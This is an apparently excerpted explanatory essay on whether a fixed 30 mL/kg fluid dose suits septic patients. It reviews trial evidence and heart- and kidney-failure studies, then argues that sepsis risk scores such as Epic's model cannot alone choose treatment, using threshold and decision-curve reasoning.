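The fixed fluid dose, 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram adult, is roughly two-fifths of the patient's blood volume. Body weight alone determines the dose, and emergency staff often have to guess it. *Personalized fluid resuscitation may reduce mortality in septic shock* (Nagy, Hollósi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these guesses are unreliable.

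### What the fluid does in the body

Hospitals usually give a crystalloid, a solution of salts in water. Eraky, Mokhtar and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* that this fluid can pass through the walls of blood vessels, so some of it ends up in the surrounding tissue. Only the part that stays in the vessels can help the circulation.

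Blood flows back to the heart because the pressure in the veins is slightly higher than the pressure in the right atrium, the chamber it enters. In sepsis the veins widen, the pressure in them drops, and less blood returns. Fluid raises that pressure again, so more blood reaches the heart and stretches its muscle, which makes it contract harder and pump out more with each beat. Beyond a certain point, as Araghi (2026) explains in *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis*, more filling raises the pressure in the heart without usefully raising its output. The pressure backs up into the vessels of the lungs and pushes water into the air sacs. A weak heart can reach that point sooner than a healthy one.

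Blood vessels leak in sepsis partly because inflammation strips away the glycocalyx, a thin gel that normally lines them and helps hold fluid in. Rapid infusion can strip away more, because overfilling releases a hormone that damages the gel. Araghi notes that even in patients with shock whose hearts did respond to fluid, most of the improvement disappeared within an hour. The leaked fluid stays in the tissues longer. In the lungs, it interferes with the uptake of oxygen. In the kidneys, it can raise the pressure enough to reduce blood flow, so a patient may pass less urine after receiving fluid meant to restore it.

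Araghi distinguishes fluid responsiveness from fluid tolerance. Responsiveness means the heart will pump noticeably more blood if the patient gets more fluid. Tolerance means the lungs, kidneys and veins can take the extra volume without harm. A patient can have either without the other. Araghi would give more fluid only to patients who have both, and would use vasopressors for those who respond to fluid but cannot tolerate it. Roughly half of unstable intensive care patients do not respond at any given moment. The share who do not respond is probably lower among people who have just reached an emergency department, since most intensive care patients have already had fluid.

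Heart failure can reduce both properties, while kidney failure mainly reduces tolerance. A dialysis patient with widened vessels may pump much more blood after a litre of fluid but have no way to get rid of the fluid. So Hart and the charge nurse could both have been partly right about the woman with the catheter.

### Trials in which more fluid meant more deaths

The strongest evidence that fluid can kill comes from FEAST, a trial in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation* (Maitland, George and colleagues, 2013) describes how the investigators randomly assigned 3,141 children with severe feverish illness and signs of poor circulation to rapid infusions of saline, rapid infusions of albumin (a blood protein in solution), or no rapid infusion. The first infusion was 20 millilitres per kilogram, which the investigators later raised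 to 40. *Management of severe paediatric malaria in resource-limited settings* reports that 10.5 percent of the saline group and 10.6 percent of the albumin group died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3 percent of the children who got neither, or about one extra death for every 30 children treated. The trial's safety monitoring committee stopped it early.

Maitland and colleagues expected to find that the extra deaths were caused by fluid in the lungs or swelling of the brain. Most of the difference came from deaths in which the circulation collapsed, which occurred in 4.6 percent of the children given rapid infusions and 2.6 percent of the others. Deaths from breathing failure were also more common with the infusions, at 2.2 against 1.3 percent, but that difference could be chance. The infusions appeared to work at first, because after an hour the signs of shock that a nurse could check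 in the pulse and skin had cleared in 43 percent of the children who received them and 32 percent of those who did not. Among the children who had improved, the estimated risk of death was still about twice as high with the infusions, though that estimate is imprecise.

A list of exceptions would not have prevented the harm either, because the investigators had already excluded children with chronic kidney failure, fluid in the lungs and other conditions that rule out extra fluid. The relative increase in deaths was larger in children who arrived with normal oxygen levels than in those who arrived short of oxygen, the opposite of what most clinicians would guess. Nobody has fully explained this. Eraky and colleagues mention one possible explanation, which is that the chloride in these fluids makes the blood more acidic.

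However, FEAST is a poor model of an American emergency department. More than half of the children had malaria parasites in their blood, about a third had severe anaemia, and the hospitals had no mechanical ventilators, only hand-pumped bags for short-term use.

*Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality* (Andrews, Semler and colleagues, 2017) reports a smaller trial in Zambia, which compared usual care with a protocol of fluid, vasopressors and blood transfusion in adults with sepsis and low blood pressure. Among the 209 patients analysed, 48.1 percent of those on the protocol died in hospital, compared with 33.0 percent of those given usual care. Nine in ten patients had HIV and almost none could get a ventilator, according to JournalFeed's *Better Sepsis Care in Resource-Limited Settings*. Patients on the protocol more often developed fast breathing and low oxygen,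 as one would expect if fluid had reached their lungs. They also received dopamine far more often, so fluid may not account for all of the difference in deaths.

Patients in the Zambian trial received about 3.5 litres in six hours with the protocol and 2 litres with usual care. Two litres is close to the fixed dose for a 70-kilogram adult, so the trial shows that going far beyond that dose can be dangerous, but not that the dose itself is. FEAST doesn't fit Araghi's conclusion, drawn from both trials, that harm appears when protocols push volumes well beyond 50 to 70 millilitres per kilogram. The children in FEAST's infusion groups had received a median of 40 millilitres per kilogram of all fluids after eight hours, against 10 in the control group, according to *Mortality risk over time after early fluid resuscitation in African children*.

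A recent Rwandan study is much weaker evidence of harm, though its results look even more alarming. *Compliance with the 2021 surviving sepsis campaign Hour-1 Bundle* (Mahoro, Mvukiyehe and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 patients at one hospital. Of the 75 who received at least 2 litres in the first hour, 68 died, compared with 32 of the other 85. After adjustment, the odds of death were still 19 times as high, too large to be a believable effect of fluid. Clinicians had probably given the most fluid to the patients closest to death. Fluid that followed the bundle was not associated with more deaths.

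### Trials in hospitals with intensive care

Three large trials compared lower and higher volumes of fluid where ventilators were available. CLASSIC took place in European intensive care units, CLOVERS in American hospitals, and ARISE FLUIDS in 51 hospitals in three countries. The table combines figures from *Fluids in sepsis*, Physician's Weekly's *Restrictive vs Liberal Fluid Strategies Similar for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*, Araghi's review and the ARISE FLUIDS report by Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026).

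| Trial | Patients | Fluid before enrolment | Extra fluid in the higher-volume group | 90-day deaths, lower volume | 90-day deaths, higher volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1,554 | about 3 litres | about 2 litres | 42.3% | 42.1% |
| CLOVERS | 1,563 | 1 to 3 litres | 2.1 litres | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 1,000 | about 1.5 litres | 1.1 litres | 16.4% | 14.4% |

None of the three trials found a clear difference in deaths. But none tested the fixed dose against a smaller dose or no fluid, because every trial enrolled people who had already received fluid. In CLASSIC, the typical patient had received more than the fixed dose before enrollment, so its result is about treatment after that dose. Only some of the patients in CLOVERS had received the full dose by then.

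ARISE FLUIDS comes closest to testing the fixed dose. It enrolled patients with septic shock who had already received 1 to 2 litres of fluid, with a median of 18 millilitres per kilogram. Over the next six hours, the lower-volume group, which started vasopressors early, received a median of 7 millilitres per kilogram more, and the higher-volume group received 20 more. Adding the medians gives a rough total for the typical patient of 25 millilitres per kilogram in the lower-volume group and 38 in the higher-volume group, so the trial compared a little less than the fixed dose with a little more.

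Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital. The risk of death by day 90 was 1.14 times as high with less fluid as with more (95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54), which is compatible with anything from 15 percent fewer deaths to 54 percent more. One intensive care specialist, commenting on the abstract of Peake and colleagues for a McMaster University service, argued that the trial was too small to be conclusive and that early fluid might still offer a better chance of survival. The concern is reasonable, since deaths by day 28 were also more common with less fluid, at 12.9 percent compared with 10.0 percent.

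The clearest difference was in fluid on the lungs, which doctors recorded in 24 patients in the higher-volume group and 3 in the other (5.0 against 0.6 percent). That is about one additional case for every 23 patients given the higher volume. Peake and colleagues acknowledge that staff knew which treatment each patient was getting and may have looked harder for this complication after giving more fluid. About 15 percent of each group needed a ventilator, so many of the extra cases were probably mild or treatable.

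These patients were also unusually likely to tolerate fluid, because the investigators excluded people who had to restrict it for existing conditions such as heart failure. Another large trial, CRISTAL, which compared types of fluid, excluded patients on dialysis, according to Eraky and colleagues. These exclusions are understandable, but they leave the patients whom nurses and doctors worry about most out of the best evidence.

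*Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis* (Ali, Kordi and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine randomised trials, all from before ARISE FLUIDS. The risk of death with less fluid was 0.99 times the risk with more, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.08. Patients given less fluid had 11 percent less kidney injury and 31 percent less acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. On average, in hospitals that can support failing organs, somewhat more fluid seems to cause some extra complications without changing deaths very much.

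A British trial called EVIS, which compares fluid with vasopressors in patients with low blood pressure and raised lactate, should add to this evidence. DataLookout's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis*, a copy of the trial's registry record, lists it as still recruiting, with the main data due in November 2026. The organisers have cut their target from 3,286 patients to about 1,000. Judging by ARISE FLUIDS, a trial of that size will probably also leave the effect on deaths uncertain.

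### Fitting the volume to the patient

All of these trials compared one general strategy with another. If fluid helps some patients and harms others, the two effects can cancel out in the average, so the useful comparison is between a fixed volume and one adjusted to each patient's response. Nagy and colleagues found 10 randomised trials that made this comparison, with 1,011 patients in total. In most of them, clinicians used ultrasound or a similar measurement to check whether more fluid would make the heart pump more blood. A common test is to raise the patient's legs, which briefly sends blood from the legs towards the heart and can be reversed by lowering them.

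Eight of the trials, with 901 patients, reported deaths at about 30 days. The odds of death with individualised volumes were 0.62 times the odds with a set volume (interval 0.42 to 0.93). If, hypothetically, 30 of every 100 patients died with a set volume, this ratio would mean 21 deaths with individualised volumes, and the interval would allow 15 to 28.

That would be a remarkable benefit, but there are reasons to doubt its size. Most of the trials were small and came from one hospital each. When Nagy and colleagues left out any one of three particular trials, the result was no longer statistically significant, although the estimate always stayed between 0.55 and 0.70. Clinicians necessarily knew which treatment they were giving. There were too few trials to check whether others with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The pooled data also showed no clear difference in dialysis,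 time on a ventilator or length of stay, and a treatment that prevented a third of deaths would probably affect at least one of these.

FRESH, one of the better-known trials in the group, compared fluid guided by measurements after a leg raise with usual care in 124 patients at 13 American and British hospitals. Araghi reports that 5.1 percent of the guided group needed dialysis, against 17.5 percent with usual care, and that 17.7 percent needed a ventilator, against 34.1 percent. Clinicians giving usual care could already adjust the volume, so the trial tests the effect of better measurements more than the effect of abandoning a fixed dose.

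In a related trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, clinicians chose the treatment without a machine. They treated 424 Latin American patients, guided by either lactate or capillary refill time, which is how quickly colour returns to a fingertip after someone presses on it. Patients in the refill-time group received less fluid, and 34.9 percent of them died within 28 days, compared with 43.4 percent in the lactate group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. A larger successor, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, did not confirm a reduction in deaths, though patients in the refill-time group needed organ support for less time.

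One trial in Nagy's group used a simple rule that a hospital could write into a protocol. Clinicians checked by ultrasound for signs such as a weak left ventricle, a swollen right one or water in the lungs. They gave the usual 30 millilitres per kilogram to patients with none of the signs, gave fluid cautiously to those with one, and relied on vasopressors instead for those with two. The trial had only 94 patients, too few to show that the rule saves lives, but it does show that one procedure can include both a standard dose and a check for exceptions.

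### Patients with failing hearts or kidneys

Several studies contradict the simple assumption that a fixed dose of two litres of fluid must be dangerous for patients with heart or kidney failure because they cannot handle it. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient* (Ward, Acharya and Loschner, 2026) reviews these studies. (HFpEF is a form of heart failure in which the heart squeezes normally but fills poorly.) Khan and colleagues studied patients with sepsis who also had heart failure, liver cirrhosis or end-stage kidney disease, and found no difference in ventilator use between those who received the full dose and those who did not. A later meta-analysis of patients with heart or kidney failure found no increase in adverse events. Another, by Vaeli Zadeh and colleagues, combined four studies and found more deaths in hospital among patients who received less than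 the full dose.

A plausible medical reason for this is that low blood pressure can damage organs within hours, while hospitals can treat fluid in the lungs with oxygen, ventilators and urgent dialysis. A patient may therefore be better off with fluid in the lungs than with untreated shock.

Acharya, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Fluid resuscitation and outcomes in heart failure patients with severe sepsis*, examined the charts of 312 patients with heart failure at a hospital in North Carolina. Within six hours, 123 had received at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, and 189 had not. The first group received 3.2 litres on average and the second 1.1. In the first group, 33 percent died and 33 percent were put on ventilators, compared with 30 percent and 27 percent in the second. Chance could explain both differences.

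The patients given the full dose had lower blood pressure on arrival, and more of them needed vasopressors (67 against 46 percent). They were apparently sicker but died at about the same rate, which counts in favour of the fluid. After adjustment, Acharya and colleagues found 5 percent lower odds of death for each additional 250 millilitres, though in their abstract they wrongly attribute the 5 percent to the full dose as a whole. Ward and colleagues (Acharya co-wrote both papers) later gave a figure of 12 percent per 250 millilitres for heart failure patients, but their analysis included patients without heart failure and left out everyone who had received less than the full dose.

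If each 250 millilitres lowered the odds of death by 5 percent, the 2.1-litre difference between the two groups would lower them by about 35 percent, a very strong effect. Yet the unadjusted death rate was slightly higher with more fluid, so the benefit depends entirely on the adjustment. The model adjusted for the number of vasopressors, which reflects how ill a patient is but can also change with the amount of fluid given. Timing may also distort the result, since a patient who dies after two hours cannot receive six hours of fluid.

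A deeper problem is that doctors chose who got the full dose. Ward and colleagues found three studies of how much fluid patients received, and heart failure patients received less in all three. Doctors also decide which heart failure patients receive less. Someone with swollen legs and crackling lungs will probably get a small amount, while someone who looks dehydrated after three days of vomiting may get the full dose. If doctors choose well, the full dose will look safe in the records because they mostly gave it to people who could tolerate it.

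An invented example shows how far a comparison of overall death rates can mislead. Suppose a hospital treats 200 septic patients with heart failure, half of whom can tolerate the full dose. Compared with a smaller dose, the full dose lowers the death rate from 20 to 15 percent among patients who can tolerate it and raises it from 30 to 40 percent among the rest. Doctors give the full dose to 80 of the patients who can tolerate it and 10 of those who cannot. Of the 90 patients who receive the full dose, 16 die (18 percent), compared with 31 of the 110 who receive less (28 percent).

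A researcher with these records would conclude that the full dose protects heart failure patients. The hospital might then require it for all of them, and deaths would rise from 47 to 55. The records were accurate, but the full dose had been safe because doctors chose which patients received it, and the new rule would remove that choice. A hardwired protocol also removes it whenever staff follow the protocol without exceptions.

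This doesn't prove that the reassuring studies are wrong. Selection can also make fluid look worse than it is because, as with the bundle, sicker patients often get more of it. Ali and colleagues found that in observational studies of sepsis patients in general, those who got less fluid had a 31 percent lower risk of death, while randomised trials showed no difference. They suspected that doctors' reasons for choosing a volume had distorted the observational result. Observational data in the heart failure studies often favour more fluid, and it would be inconsistent to trust one set of observational studies and dismiss the other.

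Some of the newer heart failure studies do point to harm. Weng and Xu studied patients with sepsis and acutely decompensated heart failure, meaning heart failure that was getting worse at the time. According to Ward and colleagues, survival was best with 10 to 15 millilitres per kilogram in the first three hours, or about 0.7 to 1 litre for a 70-kilogram adult. Above 20 millilitres per kilogram, more patients needed a breathing tube. Beagle and colleagues studied heart failure patients with no sign of overload on arrival, and found that the risk of dying or going to a hospice rose almost linearly with the volume given. Both studies looked back at care that doctors had chosen, so they share the weakness of the studies on the other side.

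Weng and Xu's result suggests that it is more useful to distinguish patients by their current condition than by their diagnosis. Software that checks only the list of diagnoses would treat a stable, dehydrated patient with heart failure the same way as one who is already short of breath with fluid in the lungs.

There is much less evidence about dialysis patients. Only 26 of the 312 patients in Acharya's study were on dialysis, and Khan's study grouped kidney failure with two other conditions, so these data can't show whether the full dose kills more dialysis patients than it saves. The physiology is a good reason for caution, but the studies don't justify refusing fluid to all dialysis patients.

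### The danger of giving too little

Delaying fluid out of fear can also hurt patients. Ward and colleagues describe a study by Leisman and colleagues in which heart failure and kidney failure were both associated with a significant delay in starting fluid. Patients who started within two hours died less often, including those with heart failure. Clinicians may recognise straightforward cases sooner, so the delay may not have caused all of the difference. Still, a protocol that made staff afraid to start fluid would be a poor remedy for their fear of stopping it.

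No large trial has tested giving adults in septic shock very little fluid from the outset. FEAST compared fluid with almost none, but only in children without severely low blood pressure. All 29 children with severely low blood pressure received rapid infusions, and 18 of them died. They had no comparison group, so the trial could not show whether they would have done better with less fluid.

Ward and colleagues advise clinicians to start fluid promptly in every septic patient, and to examine the patient and search the chart for heart failure while it runs. The European guideline that Araghi describes would easily allow this because it suggests up to 30 millilitres per kilogram, whereas the American one suggests at least that much. Starting the drip and finishing the full 2.1 litres are separate decisions, since a patient in shock may need fluid but be unable to tolerate that much. A protocol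 that orders the whole volume at once leaves no natural point at which anyone has to check whether the patient can tolerate it.

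## Why can a risk score alone not choose the treatment?

A sepsis score estimates how likely a patient is to have sepsis. A clinician deciding whether to give that patient two litres of fluid also needs to know how much the fluid would help if the patient has sepsis and how much it would hurt if not. The score includes neither, and hardwiring a flag to treatment means assuming in advance that both are the same for every patient. The probability of sepsis is also often lower than a flag suggests.

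### How often the flags are right

Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. Three ratios describe the result:

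- Sensitivity is the share of septic patients whom the model flags: 843 of 2,552, or 33 percent.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model leaves unflagged: 29,775 of 35,903, or 83 percent.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis: 843 of 6,971, or 12 percent.

The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven of every eight flags were false. Many of the correct flags didn't help because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 flags, or one in 38, identified a septic patient who had not received antibiotics in time.

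Epic disputed the findings, arguing that such a low threshold suits a rapid response team and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Yet *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Michigan threshold, a score of 6, was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls its definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise. Epic's argument about thresholds is sound, but it counts against hardwiring, because if the right threshold depends on who responds and what they do, one threshold is unlikely to suit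 a whole list of actions.

Researchers usually summarise a model's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the 2021 test, it was 0.63. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version performed better in four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The table adds results from Mass General Brigham, reported in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta,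 McMurry and colleagues, 2026), and from Tufts Medicine, reported in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026).

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 60% | 26% |
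| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 60% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2.9% | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | 3.3% | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The model was best at separating patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but a flag there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Of every 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 18 had sepsis, and the model flagged 11 of them. It also flagged about 4 percent of the other 982, or roughly 40 people. When a condition is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Raising the threshold helps only partly. Dutta's team found that the positive predictive value never passed 50 percent, even at scores that very few patients reached.

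The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on Sepsis-3, the research definition. At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, its positive predictive value was 11.4 percent under Sepsis-3 and 6.8 percent under a definition based on SEP-1. A hospital that uses the model to improve its SEP-1 score may therefore get more false alarms than it would expect from the published figures.

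All of these figures count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and staff have to deal with each alert. When Tuttle and colleagues checked repeatedly during each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5 to 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy, reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, and the health systems that had retrained it on theirs saw a smaller drop.

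In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the older model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the older model flagged 14.7 percent of septic patients in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

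Wong and colleagues note that some models built by other companies and universities, including COMPOSER and SepsisWatch, have generally had better reported discrimination than Epic's second version. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised, sorts patients into four risk bands instead of giving a yes or no. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.81 in outside hospitals and likelihood ratios from 0.1 in the lowest band to 8.3 in the highest. A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of disease. If, hypothetically, a patient had a 10 percent chance of sepsis beforehand (odds of 1 to 9), a result in the highest band would raise that chance to about 48 percent, a large and useful change that still leaves the diagnosis uncertain.

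### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a patient has sepsis with probability p. Treatment does an amount of good B if the patient has sepsis and an amount of harm H if not, with both measured on the same scale, such as days of life. The expected gain from treating is

pB − (1 − p)H

and treatment is worthwhile when this is greater than zero. That means pB > H − pH, so p(B + H) > H, and the clinician should treat when

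p > H / (H + B).

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the first formal medical analyses of such thresholds to Pauker and Kassirer (1975, 1980). The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the example of surgery for a tumour that may be malignant. Operating at a 10 percent probability of malignancy makes sense if surgery helps a patient with a malignant tumour nine times as much as it harms a patient with a benign one. Surgeons who use that threshold accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. With a 40 percent threshold, they would accept at most three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

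The same guidance recommends basing the threshold on medical rather than statistical arguments. A statistical choice, such as the score that best balances sensitivity and specificity, would be the same whether the flag led to a blood test or to two litres of fluid. At Mass General Brigham, that score was 9 and would have flagged 21 percent of all encounters.

Pauker and Kassirer also considered testing before treating. In their framework, as *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (2023) summarises it, the doctor does nothing below a lower threshold, treats at once above an upper one, and in between orders a test and uses the result to decide whether to treat. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's advice fits this middle range when it calls for quick investigation of patients in whom sepsis is only possible and there is no shock. A yes-or-no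 flag has no middle range unless the action it triggers is itself an assessment.

The formula also requires a probability, but a score of 60 on Epic's 0-to-100 scale does not mean a 60 percent risk. The threshold that caught 60 percent of septic patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital has to work out from its own records what risk each score corresponds to.

### A threshold for each step

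The steps in a bundle differ greatly in how much they harm a patient who turns out not to have sepsis. The following numbers, in arbitrary points of patient benefit, are invented for illustration.

| Step | Benefit if septic (B) | Harm if not septic (H) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 9.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Antibiotics | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Fixed fluid dose | 30 | 10 | 25% |

A patient with a 5 percent chance of sepsis should get only the test. At 15 percent the patient should get the test and antibiotics, and at 30 percent all three.

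If one flag triggers the whole bundle, no threshold gives all these patients the right care. With the flag set at 2 percent, patients with a risk between 2 and 25 percent receive fluid that does more harm than good on average. With the flag set at 25 percent, patients between 10 and 25 percent miss antibiotics they should have had. Assuming the effects simply add up, the best compromise is a threshold of 13.5 percent, calculated by treating the bundle as one step with a benefit of 129.8 and a harm of 20.2. At that threshold, a patient at 12 percent misses the test and antibiotics, which together would have given an average benefit of 3 points, and a patient at 20 percent receives the whole bundle, including fluid with an expected loss of 2 points.

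SEP-1 partly avoids this problem because it requires the fluid only when blood pressure is low or lactate is high. Patients with either sign are more likely to benefit from fluid even if the flag is wrong, since a dehydrated patient without sepsis may also need it. But a hospital loses that advantage if its own protocol starts the fluid based on the flag alone.

If staff know nothing about a patient except the flag, the probability of sepsis is the flag's positive predictive value. Acting on every flag therefore does more good than harm only if that value is above the step's threshold. In the 2021 Michigan test, the positive predictive value was 12.1 percent, while 1,709 of the 31,484 unflagged patients, or 5.4 percent, also had sepsis. That flag could sensibly decide only those steps with a threshold between 5.4 and 12.1 percent.

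With the invented thresholds above, antibiotics fall inside this range, but the blood test and fluid do not. The blood test would be worth doing for unflagged patients too, because its threshold is only 2 percent, while the average flagged patient is too unlikely to have sepsis to justify fluid. The second version of the model gives a wider range, roughly 3 to 26 percent in Oregon. But the positive predictive value is an average, and a patient whose score is just above the cutoff is less likely to have sepsis than the average flagged patient.

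Dutta and colleagues tested the second version with decision curve analysis, which weighs false alarms against true ones by the same ratio of harm to benefit. They found a net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little damage. This suggests that the model is reasonable for triggering a blood test or a nurse's visit, but poor for triggering anything risky without further information. Staff usually have such information, including the patient's blood pressure, but a hardwired protocol doesn't require them to use it.

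### When the benefit depends on the patient

A perfect test for sepsis would remove the conflict between the three thresholds, since every probability would be 0 or 1, but patients would still differ in how much they gain from treatment. In the invented example, suppose fluid is worth 30 points to most septic patients but only 5 to one with a weak heart. That patient's threshold is 10 / (10 + 5), or 67 percent, instead of 25 percent. If the benefit is zero, the threshold is 100 percent. If the benefit is negative, the expected gain is below zero at every probability, even when sepsis is certain, so a more accurate flag cannot justify giving fluid.

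Hart and the charge nurse were arguing about different parts of this formula. The charge nurse relied on the flag, which is evidence about p, while Hart's objection was about B.

Dominitz and Manski argue that the best risk threshold for treatment varies with the patient's characteristics, but clinical guidelines commonly use one conventional figure. An American guideline, for instance, has recommended considering drugs to prevent breast cancer when a woman's predicted five-year risk is above 1.66 percent. Dominitz and Manski judge a rule by its regret, which is the probability that it picks the worse option multiplied by the welfare lost when it does. If the prediction model is correct and each kind of patient has the right threshold, the maximum regret shrinks to zero as the data grow, but with the wrong thresholds it can stay well above zero however much data the hospital collects. If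 the prediction model is wrong, thresholds that would suit a correct model may not be the best.

### Who is ill and who gains

Treating the patients at highest risk, instead of estimating B, can go wrong, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains. The gain from a treatment is the difference between a patient's expected outcome with it and without it. A model of baseline risk estimates only the outcome without it, which the paper calls "one half of the story". A sepsis score is even further from measuring that gain, because it estimates whether the patient will meet a definition of sepsis, not whether the patient will die.

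A hypothetical patient has a 40 percent chance of dying without the fluid and a 42 percent chance with it. Another has a 20 percent chance without it and a 14 percent chance with it. A hospital that ranks patients by risk would give the fluid to the first patient before the second, even though it would help only the second.

Risk is sometimes a good substitute for benefit. If a treatment prevents a fifth of deaths in every group, it saves 8 of 100 patients whose risk of death is 40 percent and 2 of 100 whose risk is 10 percent, so the patients at highest risk benefit most. This may be roughly true of antibiotics for bacterial sepsis. It is much less plausible for a large volume of fluid, because some conditions that raise the risk of death also make the fluid harder to tolerate. Liu and colleagues accept that an institution may have good reasons to put the neediest first, but want it to check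 how closely risk and benefit are related and to make the choice openly.

Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Researchers can instead compare similar patients who were treated differently, but only under two main conditions. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of getting each option, and the data must include the reasons for the choice. When clinicians choose freely, some of their reasons tend to be missing from the data, as was probably the case in the heart failure studies. When everyone follows a protocol, there are no comparable untreated patients. Strict compliance therefore prevents a hospital from collecting the evidence it needs to find out which patients the protocol harms. Assigning the treatment at random satisfies both conditions.

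### How the protocol changes the data

When a flag triggers treatment, the treatment changes flagged patients' outcomes, and the hospital later uses those patients' records to check or retrain the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it builds an accurate model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted. This widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the AUROC. A manager monitoring accuracy would conclude that the model was working well.

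When a hospital starts treating high-risk patients whom nobody treated before, a helpful treatment lowers the model's AUROC because fewer of the flagged patients have the bad outcome. A harmful treatment raises it. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20 percent of the patients it gives a 20 percent risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that stays calibrated after a hospital starts acting on it has been useless for treatment decisions, because either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, so they will not fit real hospitals exactly.

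Sepsis models have another problem, because the diagnosis they predict depends partly on treatment. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection if staff order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time. A protocol that orders both after every flag can make a false alarm look correct if the patient's organs are failing for another reason. Early treatment can also make a correct alarm look false, since a patient whose infection clears before any organ fails never meets the definition of sepsis.

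Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. The protocol prevents 10 of those cases but also labels 15 uninfected patients as having sepsis. The hospital's records then show 35 correct flags, although only 20 patients developed sepsis.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated their accuracy figures in this way, but they point out that the rate of sepsis did not change when the new model was introduced. This is only partly reassuring, because all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old model. The results from Mass General Brigham and Tufts are more reassuring, because clinicians there did not see the new model's scores and the AUROCs were in the same range.

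A risk score can also reflect what clinicians have already done. The original Epic model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor who had already begun treatment could raise the patient's score. Kamran and colleagues measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 when they included only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than chance, when they included only those made before the first order for a relevant test or treatment. Part of the fall came from having less data early in a stay, but the AUROC of a simpler model that ignored clinicians' orders fell less, from 0.60 to 0.51. The second version of the Epic model seems to have largely fixed this. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop when they used only predictions from before the first culture or antibiotic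 order, although under Sepsis-3 the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions from before the first lactate order.

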